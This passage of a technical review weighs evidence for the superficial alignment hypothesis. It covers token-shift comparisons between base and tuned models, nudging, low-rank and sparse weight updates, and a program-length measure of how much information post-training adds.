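| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 42% | 0.86 | 84% |
| With the new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Official chat version | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 | 0% |

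The new output layer removed all measured toxicity and all unsafe answers in both the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models. Chen and colleagues report that, on average across the two sizes, it recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. It recovered nearly all of the truthfulness gain at 7 billion parameters but only about two-thirds at 13 billion.

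The safety result is good evidence that the base model could already tell harmful requests from ordinary ones. The modified model also did better at mathematics and gave more informative answers, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. Its new output layer takes only the base model's hidden state as input, so that state must already have contained the information that distinguished harmful requests. By contrast, the model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples was more toxic than the base model and gave unsafe answers more often, perhaps because it had learned to comply helpfully from a dataset with only 13 sensitive prompts.

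Chen and colleagues define "superficial knowledge" as what the output layer can learn, a definition critics dispute, and conclude that alignment involves more than this. The differences by token position support that conclusion. The base and chat models differed most over the first ten or so tokens, where the new output layer removed almost all of the difference. The models differed less later in the answer, which Lin and colleagues took as a sign that tuning is superficial, but the new output layer removed a smaller share of those later differences.

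One test problem illustrates such a late difference. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 per dozen, two dozen mini cupcakes at $80 per dozen and six dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 per dozen, and the question is how much she spends.

- The base model added the three prices, ignored the quantities and answered $203.
- With the new output layer, it opened with "To find the total cost", worked out $204, $160 and $330 correctly, and added them up to $894.
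- The chat model laid out the same three products and gave the correct total, $694.

The orderly style transferred and helped, because writing out each item made the model take the quantities into account, but the addition at the end didn't transfer. Given the chat model's correct working up to the total, the base model's first choice for the leading digit was still 8, where the chat model wrote 6. The two models' first choices differed at about 15 places in this answer. Most of the differences were trivial, such as "There" in place of a heading mark, but this digit determined whether the answer was right. If 6 was the base model's second or third choice, Lin and colleagues' method would count the digit as marginal.

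An addition error on one problem doesn't prove that the base model can't add. But across the whole set of mathematics problems, the new output layer accounted for less than two thirds of the chat model's gain at both model sizes.

### Nudging a base model

Another way to test whether a few tokens matter is to insert them and let the base model write the rest. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) used a small tuned model to supply these tokens. A large base model writes the answer, but whenever its most probable token has a probability below a set threshold (0.3 or 0.4 in the main tests), the small model writes one word and the base model continues from there.

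The method relies on base models being uncertain at the positions where tuning changes their predictions most. For Llama-2-70B on grade-school mathematics, Fei and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.5 would catch over 80% of shifted positions while selecting only 11% of all positions. This uncertainty also matters for interpreting the whole-answer arithmetic, because at many shifted positions tuning settles a choice on which the base model had no strong preference.

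In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 are called back, and the question is how many were not. The base model, Llama-2-70B, answered 21 straight away. After the small model supplied words such as "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", it worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

| Large base model | Alone | Small tuned model alone | Large model with nudging | Official large tuned model |
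|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Inserting about 10% of the tokens was enough to match the large tuned model in two of the three model families. Part of the gain over the base model is in format. The questions came with an instruction but no worked examples, so Gemma-2-27B's score of 6.7% on grade-school mathematics probably reflects how it continues such a prompt more than how well it does arithmetic.

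The small model may also contribute some of the reasoning, since it steps in exactly where the base model is uncertain, and it determines when the answer ends. On grade-school mathematics the small Gemma model scored 63.8% by itself, so the base model doesn't account for all of the nudged score of 74.6%. Joining the last letters of words provides stronger evidence of the base model's ability. Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% of these problems and the small tuned model 4.7%, but together they solved 86%, slightly more than the large tuned model's 82%. The small model couldn't have supplied the answers, so most of the ability must have been in the base model already, though it needed a suitable start to use it.

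In other comparisons, nudging did worse than official tuning. Gemma-2-27B scored 66.8% with nudging and 75.1% with official tuning on a broad test of knowledge, and 49.9% and 69.6% on questions about dates. OLMo-7B also scored lower with nudging on the knowledge test. These gaps might come from poor choices by the small model, or from something that official tuning added to the large model.

Yang and colleagues used the same technique to study output variety, having a small tuned model insert words into Llama-3-70B's responses. They found that most of the inserted words came early, after which the base model's branching factor fell quickly. The base model could therefore produce the narrow range of continuations typical of a tuned model once it had an assistant-like opening.

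### Reasoning models

Early comparisons used chat models that gave fairly short answers. A reasoning model writes a long solution first, and the shifts follow a different pattern along it. Li and colleagues found that the mismatch between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the small Qwen base model fell to about 20% of tokens after the opening, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. The mismatch between an ordinary tuned model and a base model fell and remained low.

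The mismatch rate was about 40% at the start of sentences, compared with 15% a few tokens later. Typical mismatched words were "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". The difference in size between the two models doesn't explain the pattern, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from the same family stayed close to the large model throughout.

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. The mismatch rate alone can't establish this, since "wait" could be as purely stylistic as "however". Swapping the tokens and checking whether the answers change would test it.

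Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, token by token with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. One version was trained with SimpleRL and the other with DAPO, which restricts updates less and gives better results. Along the trained models' answers, the base and trained models' next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. They then had one model write solutions to the 2024 AIME problems and took tokens from the other wherever the two distributions clearly diverged.

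| Writer of most tokens | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

A small share of the tokens thus accounts for the whole gain in both directions. The base model's substitutes mostly looked reasonable to a human reader, yet they made the solutions go wrong. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was decisive, and a reader could hardly have told which words mattered.

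Meng and colleagues also found that the trained models rarely chose tokens to which the base model gave low probability. At the divergent positions, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's choices at these positions had a probability below 0.01 under the base model. Meng and colleagues infer that this training mostly selects among existing candidates, but they note that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may be important, since the stronger recipe had more of them.

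A whole solution can be unlikely under the base model even when each of its tokens is plausible. If the base model gave each of DAPO's 280 inserted tokens a probability of one half, it would choose all of them with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵. As with the chat answer, many other sequences would work just as well, and the base model already solves 8% of these problems unaided. But picking from the top three tokens at each step can produce an enormous number of texts, most of which don't solve the problem, so solving it requires choosing well many times in a row.

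Changing only a few token positions seems to be specific to reinforcement learning rather than typical of fine-tuning in general. Meng and colleagues found that an SFT version of the same base model diverged from it at many more positions, spread across the whole response. Other comparisons show the same pattern.

- *RAST* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter base model, given the text of its reinforcement-trained version, reproduced 95.2% of that version's path.
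- *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained on mathematics with Qwen3-14B-Base. Reinforcement learning mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while SFT also shifted many words irrelevant to the task.

This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a model trained on its own samples stays closer to its starting point. It also means we can't assume that evidence of sparse changes from reinforcement learning applies to the SFT stage of alignment fine-tuning.

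All of these comparisons follow the tuned model's text. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) instead followed the base model's own answers, so the base model was not continuing from an opening written by a tuned model. The study compared Qwen3-0.6B-Base with the larger Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on six mathematics benchmarks. The disagreement was concentrated in a few tokens, mostly within the first fifth of the answer. Words used to plan the next step made up 1.9% of all tokens but 14% of those with the most disagreement.

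They then let the large model write single tokens at points of high disagreement.

| Writer | Share of tokens from the large model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0 | 13.0% |
| Help at random positions | 25% | 26.4% |
| Help only at the start | 25% | 25.7% |
| Help at points of disagreement | about 4% | 29.1% |
| Help at points of disagreement | about 13% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, official reasoning version | 0 | 43.4% |

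The comparison with random positions shows that where the base model gets help matters much more than how much help it gets. But the helper model has 13 times as many parameters as the base model, so some of the gain must come from its greater ability. The final score is even higher than that of the small model's own reasoning version, and this extra improvement can hardly count as restoring something the base model had.

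Shen and colleagues also tried a helper of the same size, pairing Llama-3.1-8B with a version of it fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The helper closed 91% of the gap in how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded, but it had to write about 20% of the tokens to do so, which is more than "a few decision tokens".

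## How small the change to the weights can be

Chen and colleagues let training change only one layer of the network. Other researchers have asked how few numbers need to change anywhere in a model for fine-tuning to work. A smaller update can add less new information, so when a tiny one works well, the model probably had most of the ability already.

### Low-rank updates

A language model consists mostly of large matrices that multiply the numbers representing the text. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds to *W*:

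$$W' = W + AB$$

For a *d* × *k* matrix *W*, *A* is *d* × *r* and *B* is *r* × *k*, so LoRA trains *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. The rank *r* is typically between 8 and 64. The counts for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix are as follows.

| Method | Trained numbers | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |

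At rank 1, *A* is a single column and *B* a single row. The update multiplies *A* by the dot product of *B* and the input, then adds the result to the output, so it can connect only one input direction to one output direction in each matrix.

The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning is roughly the smallest number of adjustable quantities with which training still succeeds. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta found in 2020 that a small number was enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. This led Hu and colleagues to propose LoRA in 2021. But the early work used tasks that Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, consider fairly easy for modern models, so it left open whether mathematics or coding needs a larger number.

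### Thirteen trained numbers

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) developed TinyLoRA to train far fewer. It works in four steps.

1. A standard decomposition writes each frozen matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered by size. TinyLoRA keeps the two largest pieces, written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ.
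2. The update only recombines these two pieces, which takes a 2 × 2 matrix.
3. That small matrix is a weighted sum of fixed random matrices *P*ᵢ, and training adjusts only the weights *v*ᵢ.
4. Many of the model's matrices share the same *v*ᵢ.

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

One number for each relevant matrix in Qwen2.5-7B would make 196 numbers. Sharing numbers between matrices reduces the total to 13, or even to one.

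Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's 7,500 word problems. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted each problem four times in each of three passes, and a program rewarded correct final answers. They also tried SFT with updates of the same size.

| Trained numbers | Size of the update | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 91% | 83% |
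| 120 | 240 bytes | 95% | 84% |

SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the information the model has to absorb under each method. An SFT example specifies every token of a solution, including wording and layout that don't affect whether the answer is right. Nothing in the example marks which features matter, so part of a small update goes to learning irrelevant detail. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, and the only outside information is whether each one was correct, which is at most one bit per attempt. Over many fresh attempts, the features that lead to correct answers correlate with reward, while the others average out.

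John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines make a similar argument in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). One of their runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. Each attempt's reward carries at most one bit, so the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits in total, far less than a rank-1 LoRA can store. They predicted that rank 1 would be enough for this kind of reinforcement learning, and in their experiments it matched full fine-tuning. Rewards can also carry less than one bit per attempt. Some of Qu's models never succeeded, so they learned nothing from their rewards.

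SFT may also have done badly here because the model didn't write the solutions it was trained on, which mattered a lot in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Morris and colleagues accept that training on the model's own outputs might change their result. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a rank-32 adapter trained on only 100 problems to imitate a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's accuracy on two mathematics tests. The adapter had 0.27–0.49% as many parameters as the base model, which is still far more than 13 parameters.

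### The 208-bit argument

Thirteen 16-bit numbers make 208 bits, or 26 characters of plain text, the length of "Work through it carefully." Nobody could write a method for solving word problems in so little space, because it would have to cover reading the question, choosing the operations and doing the arithmetic. The rest of the update formula comes from the frozen model or from random numbers chosen without reference to the problems, so it can't add one either. The method must therefore lie in the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps toward longer answers.

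The model also can't have memorized the answers to 7,500 problems during this training, because 208 bits can't store them. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to formalize this kind of reasoning. The shorter the description of an update, the tighter the guarantee that success on the training problems will carry over to new ones.

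However, a method can be present in the frozen weights even if the model is very unlikely to use it. It takes about −log₂ *p* bits to pick out an outcome of probability *p*, so 208 bits are enough to pick out a response with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶³, which nobody would ever find by sampling. A tiny update could therefore, in principle, turn a behavior that the starting model would never show in practice into a common one. To know whether this happened, we have to look at what the model did before training.

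### How good the starting model was

The published scores for the untrained model disagree. Besides the 76%, Morris and colleagues give it 88.2% on GSM8K in a table of results on several tests, compared with 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. The 88.2% comes from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where it is the score for the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, not the Instruct version. The table's full fine-tuning figures also come from training that base model. The developers' own scores are in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

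| Reported by | Untrained model | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, main experiment | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 88.2% |
| *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 85.4% |
| *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.6% |

Under its developers' test conditions, the starting model already scored as high as it did here after training 13 numbers. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore have come from overcoming an unfavorable prompt or answer format. Competition mathematics shows the same pattern. With 13 numbers trained on harder problems, the model scored 74.6% on MATH500, while the developers report 75.5% for the starting model on the larger test from which MATH500 is drawn. This fits the reweighting view well, but it makes the result less remarkable, because a better prompt might have had much the same effect as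 training the 13 numbers.

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gives a cleaner comparison, because Zeng and colleagues didn't train it, so its figures can't have come from them. Training 16 numbers raised its average across six mathematics tests from 32.7% to 37.1%. Training 252 raised it to 45.0%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 48.0%. Training 16 numbers therefore produced 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 252 produced 80%.

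Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also been through SFT, preference training on about 150,000 pairs from areas such as mathematics and coding, and further reinforcement learning. So, as with LIMO and s1, the method needn't have come from pretraining, even if the 208-bit argument is right. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used LoRA and reinforcement learning to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 23.3% to 43.3%. The best version cost $9. They suggest that LoRA quickly adapts the format of the reasoning and leaves the model's knowledge alone. But this result has a similar problem, because their starting model had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

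Qwen models may be unusually easy to adjust. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and Zeng and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5 was trained on a large amount of synthetic data. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to perform equally well. They barely improved with fewer than five and reached 85% with 500. Five hundred numbers take up 1,000 bytes, about half a page of text, which still seems too little to hold a complete method. Larger models also needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones, as one would expect if the update mostly uses abilities the model already has.

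Thinking Machines avoided both problems by using Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from outside the Qwen family. But the rank-1 update that matched full fine-tuning on this model has 3 million numbers, or about 6 megabytes at 16 bits each, enough to store several novels. The rewards set a tighter limit of 320,000 bits, but that is still 40,000 characters, enough for a short handbook on word problems. So the bit counts don't rule out that training added a method to this base model.

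### Compressing a finished update

Researchers can also fine-tune a model fully and compress the change afterwards. In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and kept only the sign of each difference. They replaced the magnitudes in each matrix with one shared number, initially their average. They then adjusted these numbers so that the compressed model's outputs matched the tuned model's on a small sample of internet text.

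For comparison, they also compressed the same differences into rank-16 matrices. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B and its official chat version.

| Version | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.96 | 13.57 | not reported |
| Chat model | 45.32 | 22.74 | 6.56 |
| One bit per weight | 44.95 | 20.24 | 6.47 |
| Rank-16 compression | 42.42 | 5.05 | 4.99 |

The exact size of each change hardly matters, then, as long as its direction is right. But even one bit per weight adds up to about 0.8 gigabytes in a 7-billion-parameter model, some 30 million times as much as 208 bits, so the changes could still encode a lot of new knowledge or skills.

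The rank-16 version did worse at mathematics than the base model, which shows that the change made by full fine-tuning was not low-rank. A low-rank change might still have worked, because training a low-rank update from the start can find a different solution from the one full fine-tuning finds.

### Sparse updates

A change can also be small in the number of weights it affects. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after each stage of post-training. Reinforcement learning, in which they include preference training, left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6–15% for SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after over 8,000 steps of training from a base model.

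When two training runs were repeated with only the previously changed weights allowed to move, the new models did at least as well on the tests, and more than 90% of their weights were the same as in the models from the full runs. But this method can't find a small update in advance, because it needs the full run first to identify which weights to train.

Although the changes were sparse, they were not simple. They had almost the highest rank possible, unlike a small LoRA update, which has low rank. Recording which 20% of 7 billion weights changed takes about 5 billion bits, not counting the values of the changes.

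Much of the sparsity depends on how computers store the weights. Models commonly use the 16-bit format bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), bfloat16 rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For example, a weight of 0.5 would stay at 0.5 after a change of 0.001.

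Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*The Path Not Taken*, 2025) repeated the count with a test suited to this format and found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, which made each change larger. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it also mostly disappeared when they stored the weights more precisely, although the models performed no better. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that sparsity falls as training goes on, which makes sense if small updates accumulate until they are large enough to change the stored weights.

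Reinforcement learning still seems to change weights less than SFT does, and different runs change many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from one model but used different data. For any two runs, the weights that changed in both made up about 58% of those that changed in either, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. The starting model therefore partly determines which weights change, but we can't infer from this whether it could already do what the trained model does.

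### Where low-rank training falls behind

If fine-tuning only brought out existing behavior, a low rank might always be enough. Biderman and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, choosing the best learning rate for each method. They trained some models on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text from these subjects, and others on questions with answers.

| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
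|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | Coding | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Coding questions and answers | Coding | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

Even a high rank fell well short of full fine-tuning when there was a lot of new text to learn from. With questions and answers, rank 256 was enough, but rank 64 reached only 41.7% in coding. On a general mixture that included conversations, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality. This is fairly good evidence for the style claim, because learning to chat took the smallest updates and learning from a lot of new text took the largest.

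Full fine-tuning on code produced a weight change with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings. Biderman and colleagues caution that this only shows what full fine-tuning usually produces. Adding a little random noise to a matrix also produces a high-rank change.

Thinking Machines reconcile many of these results by comparing the size of the update with the information in the data. LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but slowed when a dataset exceeded its capacity. They cite an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and put the information in text at around 1 bit per token. By those figures, a rank-1 update to an 8-billion-parameter model could store about eight times the information in LIMA's 750,000 training tokens. Even if a rank-1 update reproduced LIMA's results, the small rank alone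 wouldn't show that the model had learned nothing new from the examples.

LoRA can also fail for reasons unrelated to capacity. Thinking Machines found that it did worse with large batches, whatever the rank, and when applied only to the attention layers. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports an extreme case from reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B. In a single run with large batches, LoRA ended at 20.3% accuracy on the training problems with rank 8 but only 3.5% with rank 256, while another kind of small adapter reached 65.8%. Since the larger LoRA update did worse, a failure at some size doesn't prove that the task needs a bigger change.

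### Small changes to weights and large changes in behavior

A model uses the same weights for every token it reads or writes, so if 13 numbers adjust 196 matrices, they affect about 98,000 matrix multiplications over a 500-token answer. Each effect may be slight, but changing one word can change the rest of the answer.

Suppose that one number in an update controls how strongly a model leans toward refusing harmful requests. Reversing its sign, a change of a single bit, could turn a model that refuses them into one that complies. The 208-bit argument is right that the rest of the network must already contain what it takes to refuse and to comply. But the size of the update doesn't show how often the model complied before.

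Shuttleworth and colleagues found that two updates can also have the same effect on a task but different effects elsewhere. LoRA often gave a weight matrix strong new directions, unlike any in the original, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never did. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics with LoRA, they cut the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size. This lowered accuracy in mathematics by 0.1% but undid a third of the damage that training had done to the model's general predictions.

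LoRA usually did less of this damage than full fine-tuning, but not with every setting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a small model on six tasks in a row, the LoRA versions lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned ones. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning with a suitably low learning rate can both learn more and forget less than LoRA. Restricting an update to a low rank therefore does not guarantee that the model's other behavior stays the same.

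A very large change to the weights can also have no effect. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a model's matrices so that the rotations canceled out. The stored numbers changed, but the model's outputs stayed the same.

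## Measuring how much information adaptation adds

A thousand examples, thirteen trained parameters and a one-page prompt are all small, but they are measured in different units, so it's hard to compare them or to tell whether they are evidence for the same thing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert all three to bits by treating whatever adapts a model to a task as a computer program and measuring the program's length.

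### Task complexity

A task *T*, in their definition, consists of possible inputs with a probability for each, possible outputs, and a rule for scoring an output. In grade-school mathematics the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The task complexity at performance δ is the length of the shortest program *P* that scores at least δ:

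$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

Such a program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of word problems it would need everything required to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. A second version of the definition gives the program free use of a model's weights θ:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

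*P*<sub>θ</sub> is the program *P* with access to the weights. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

These definitions adapt Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Task complexity extends the idea to many inputs and to imperfect scores.

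The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, no short program can do well by itself, but a short program with access to a pretrained model can. This version no longer depends on what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean, but it still requires cutoffs for program length and score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid choosing cutoffs by plotting the best score they can find at each length.

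### How a method becomes a program

Each of the three kinds of evidence corresponds to a kind of program.

| Method | What the program stores | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | a compressed prompt | puts the prompt before each question |
| Fine-tuning on examples | compressed examples | trains the model on them, then answers |
| Adapter (LoRA) | the trained adapter weights, usually 16 bits each | adds them to the model, then answers |

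The compression uses the model's own predictions. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 0.5 takes one bit and a token with probability 0.01 takes 6.6. Text that the model already predicts well therefore takes few bits to store. The program compresses each batch of examples just before training on it, so later batches take fewer bits as the model learns. The mathematics data comes from MetaMath, an expanded version of GSM8K's training set with 395,000 examples. With the smallest model in the study, the compressed data takes up about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or about 76 bits per example, which is less than ten characters of plain text.

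The count includes the Python script but not the software libraries it calls. Someone could exploit this rule by hiding a solution in a library. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they didn't, and the most specialized library they used only does the compression. They also prove that switching to a different programming language or set of libraries changes every length by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for a program of a million bits, but it could be as large as an entire 4,000-bit program.

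The count also leaves out the effort spent searching for the program. It still includes any information the search discovered, because that has to go into the program. A four-digit code takes only about 13 bits to write down, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try 10,000 combinations. Similarly, a small adapter may result from training on hundreds of thousands of examples.

### What short programs achieve

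Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion). Most experiments used each model as it was after the first stage of pretraining. Olmo 3 gets much of its instruction data later, during midtraining, so exposure to such data is less of a concern here than with URIAL's results on recent base models.

The three tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and the checkable instructions of IFEval. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

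| Model and task | Score before adaptation | Score after | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | below 30% | 72.2% | 4,358 bits |
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | below 30% | 78.4% | about 1.2 million bits |
| Olmo 3 7B, translation | 22.6 BLEU | 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 bits |

On IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with programs of slightly more than 10⁷ bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. Instruction following, the task closest to what alignment fine-tuning teaches, therefore didn't take especially few bits.

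Most of each 4,000-bit program is ordinary code. The prompting script takes 3,704 bits. If both short programs in the table use prompts, as the best programs at this length usually do, the compressed prompts take only about 650 and 290 bits, equivalent to 82 and 36 characters. Like the 13 trained numbers, prompts this short can't contain a method, so the models must already have had these abilities.

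The size of the improvement is less informative. The starting scores come from base models with a minimal prompt, so some of the jump from below 30% to 72.2% probably comes from getting the model to answer at all, and in a form the scoring code recognizes. The second program in the table is about 275 times as long as the first but adds only six points.

Prompts worked best at the shortest program lengths, training on a subset of the examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. The three approaches are ways of finding short programs in different length ranges, rather than competing explanations of why adaptation is easy. The boundaries between these ranges depend partly on hardware. Vergara-Browne and colleagues added examples to their prompts until a single 80-gigabyte processor ran out of memory, so prompting might have covered a wider range on a larger machine.

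### Before and after post-training

They then repeated the search on SmolLM3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 before pretraining (with random weights), after pretraining and after post-training. The best score they found for Olmo 3 on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. On IFEval, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The 26.6% is high for a model with no pretraining, probably because IFEval checks only rules such as "do not use commas", which nonsense can satisfy.

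Post-training again raised SmolLM3's best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Program length changed much more.

| Model | Length needed for its best score |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after pretraining, GSM8K | 5 × 10⁶ bits (about 0.6 megabytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B after pretraining, IFEval | 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (about 3 megabytes) |
| SmolLM3 after pretraining, GSM8K | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (about 6 gigabytes) |
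| Both models after post-training | little gain beyond 10⁴ bits (about 1 kilobyte) |

The figure in gigabytes is almost certainly far too high, because it measures a wastefully written program. That program is in effect a complete copy of the fine-tuned model, since its size is about what is needed to store all 3 billion of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each. But those weights came from training on the MetaMath examples, which compress to 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored the compressed examples and repeated the training exactly would produce the same model, with the same score, in about 4 megabytes. "Megabytes" is therefore a fair description of what these base models needed.

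Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the drop in length as what it means for post-training to bring out what a model learned in pretraining. In a lay summary for the ICML conference, Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that their results support the intuition that "post-training does not add much new information". Their definitions allow a rough estimate of how much it does add. If θ₀ is the pretrained model and θ₁ the tuned one, the length of the program that works without any model cancels out:

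$$I(T_\delta; \theta_1) - I(T_\delta; \theta_0) = C(T_\delta \mid \theta_0) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta_1)$$

For Olmo 3 7B at 67.6% on GSM8K, the right-hand side is about 5 million bits, roughly enough to store the text of a novel. That is tiny compared with the 23.7 terabytes of text in the first stage of pretraining, although this compares compressed examples with uncompressed text. The 5 million bits still matter to someone who has only the base model, because they must supply them or accept a lower score.

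The result fits well with the claim that pretraining supplies most of the information a model uses on these tasks, but it contradicts the view that post-training is a minor finishing step. This framework also doesn't distinguish between bringing out an ability and adding information about how to use it, since both shorten the program that remains to be written.

Two features of the comparison probably exaggerate the effect of general post-training. First, the developers of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, so the tuned models had already been adapted to those tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and, to separate out the effect, plot the same curves for translation and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but they draw no separate conclusion from those curves. Second, the pretrained models seem to date from before midtraining,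 in which SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens and Olmo 3 on another 150 billion. If so, the comparison counts whatever the models learned in midtraining as an effect of post-training.

### Three replies to earlier work

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use their measure to reconsider three earlier results. The first is the finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that accuracy keeps rising as a model trains on more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that any hypothesis about adaptation must specify a target score, because some tasks may need unlimited information as the target approaches a perfect score. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

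This is a good answer to the objection that slow improvement refutes the hypothesis, but it requires giving up one of the disputed claims, that a few examples bring a model to its ceiling. The new version is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify a maximum length, a minimum score or how many tasks count as "many". It also doesn't address the other main finding of Raghavendra and colleagues, that fine-tuning can teach a model recent news.

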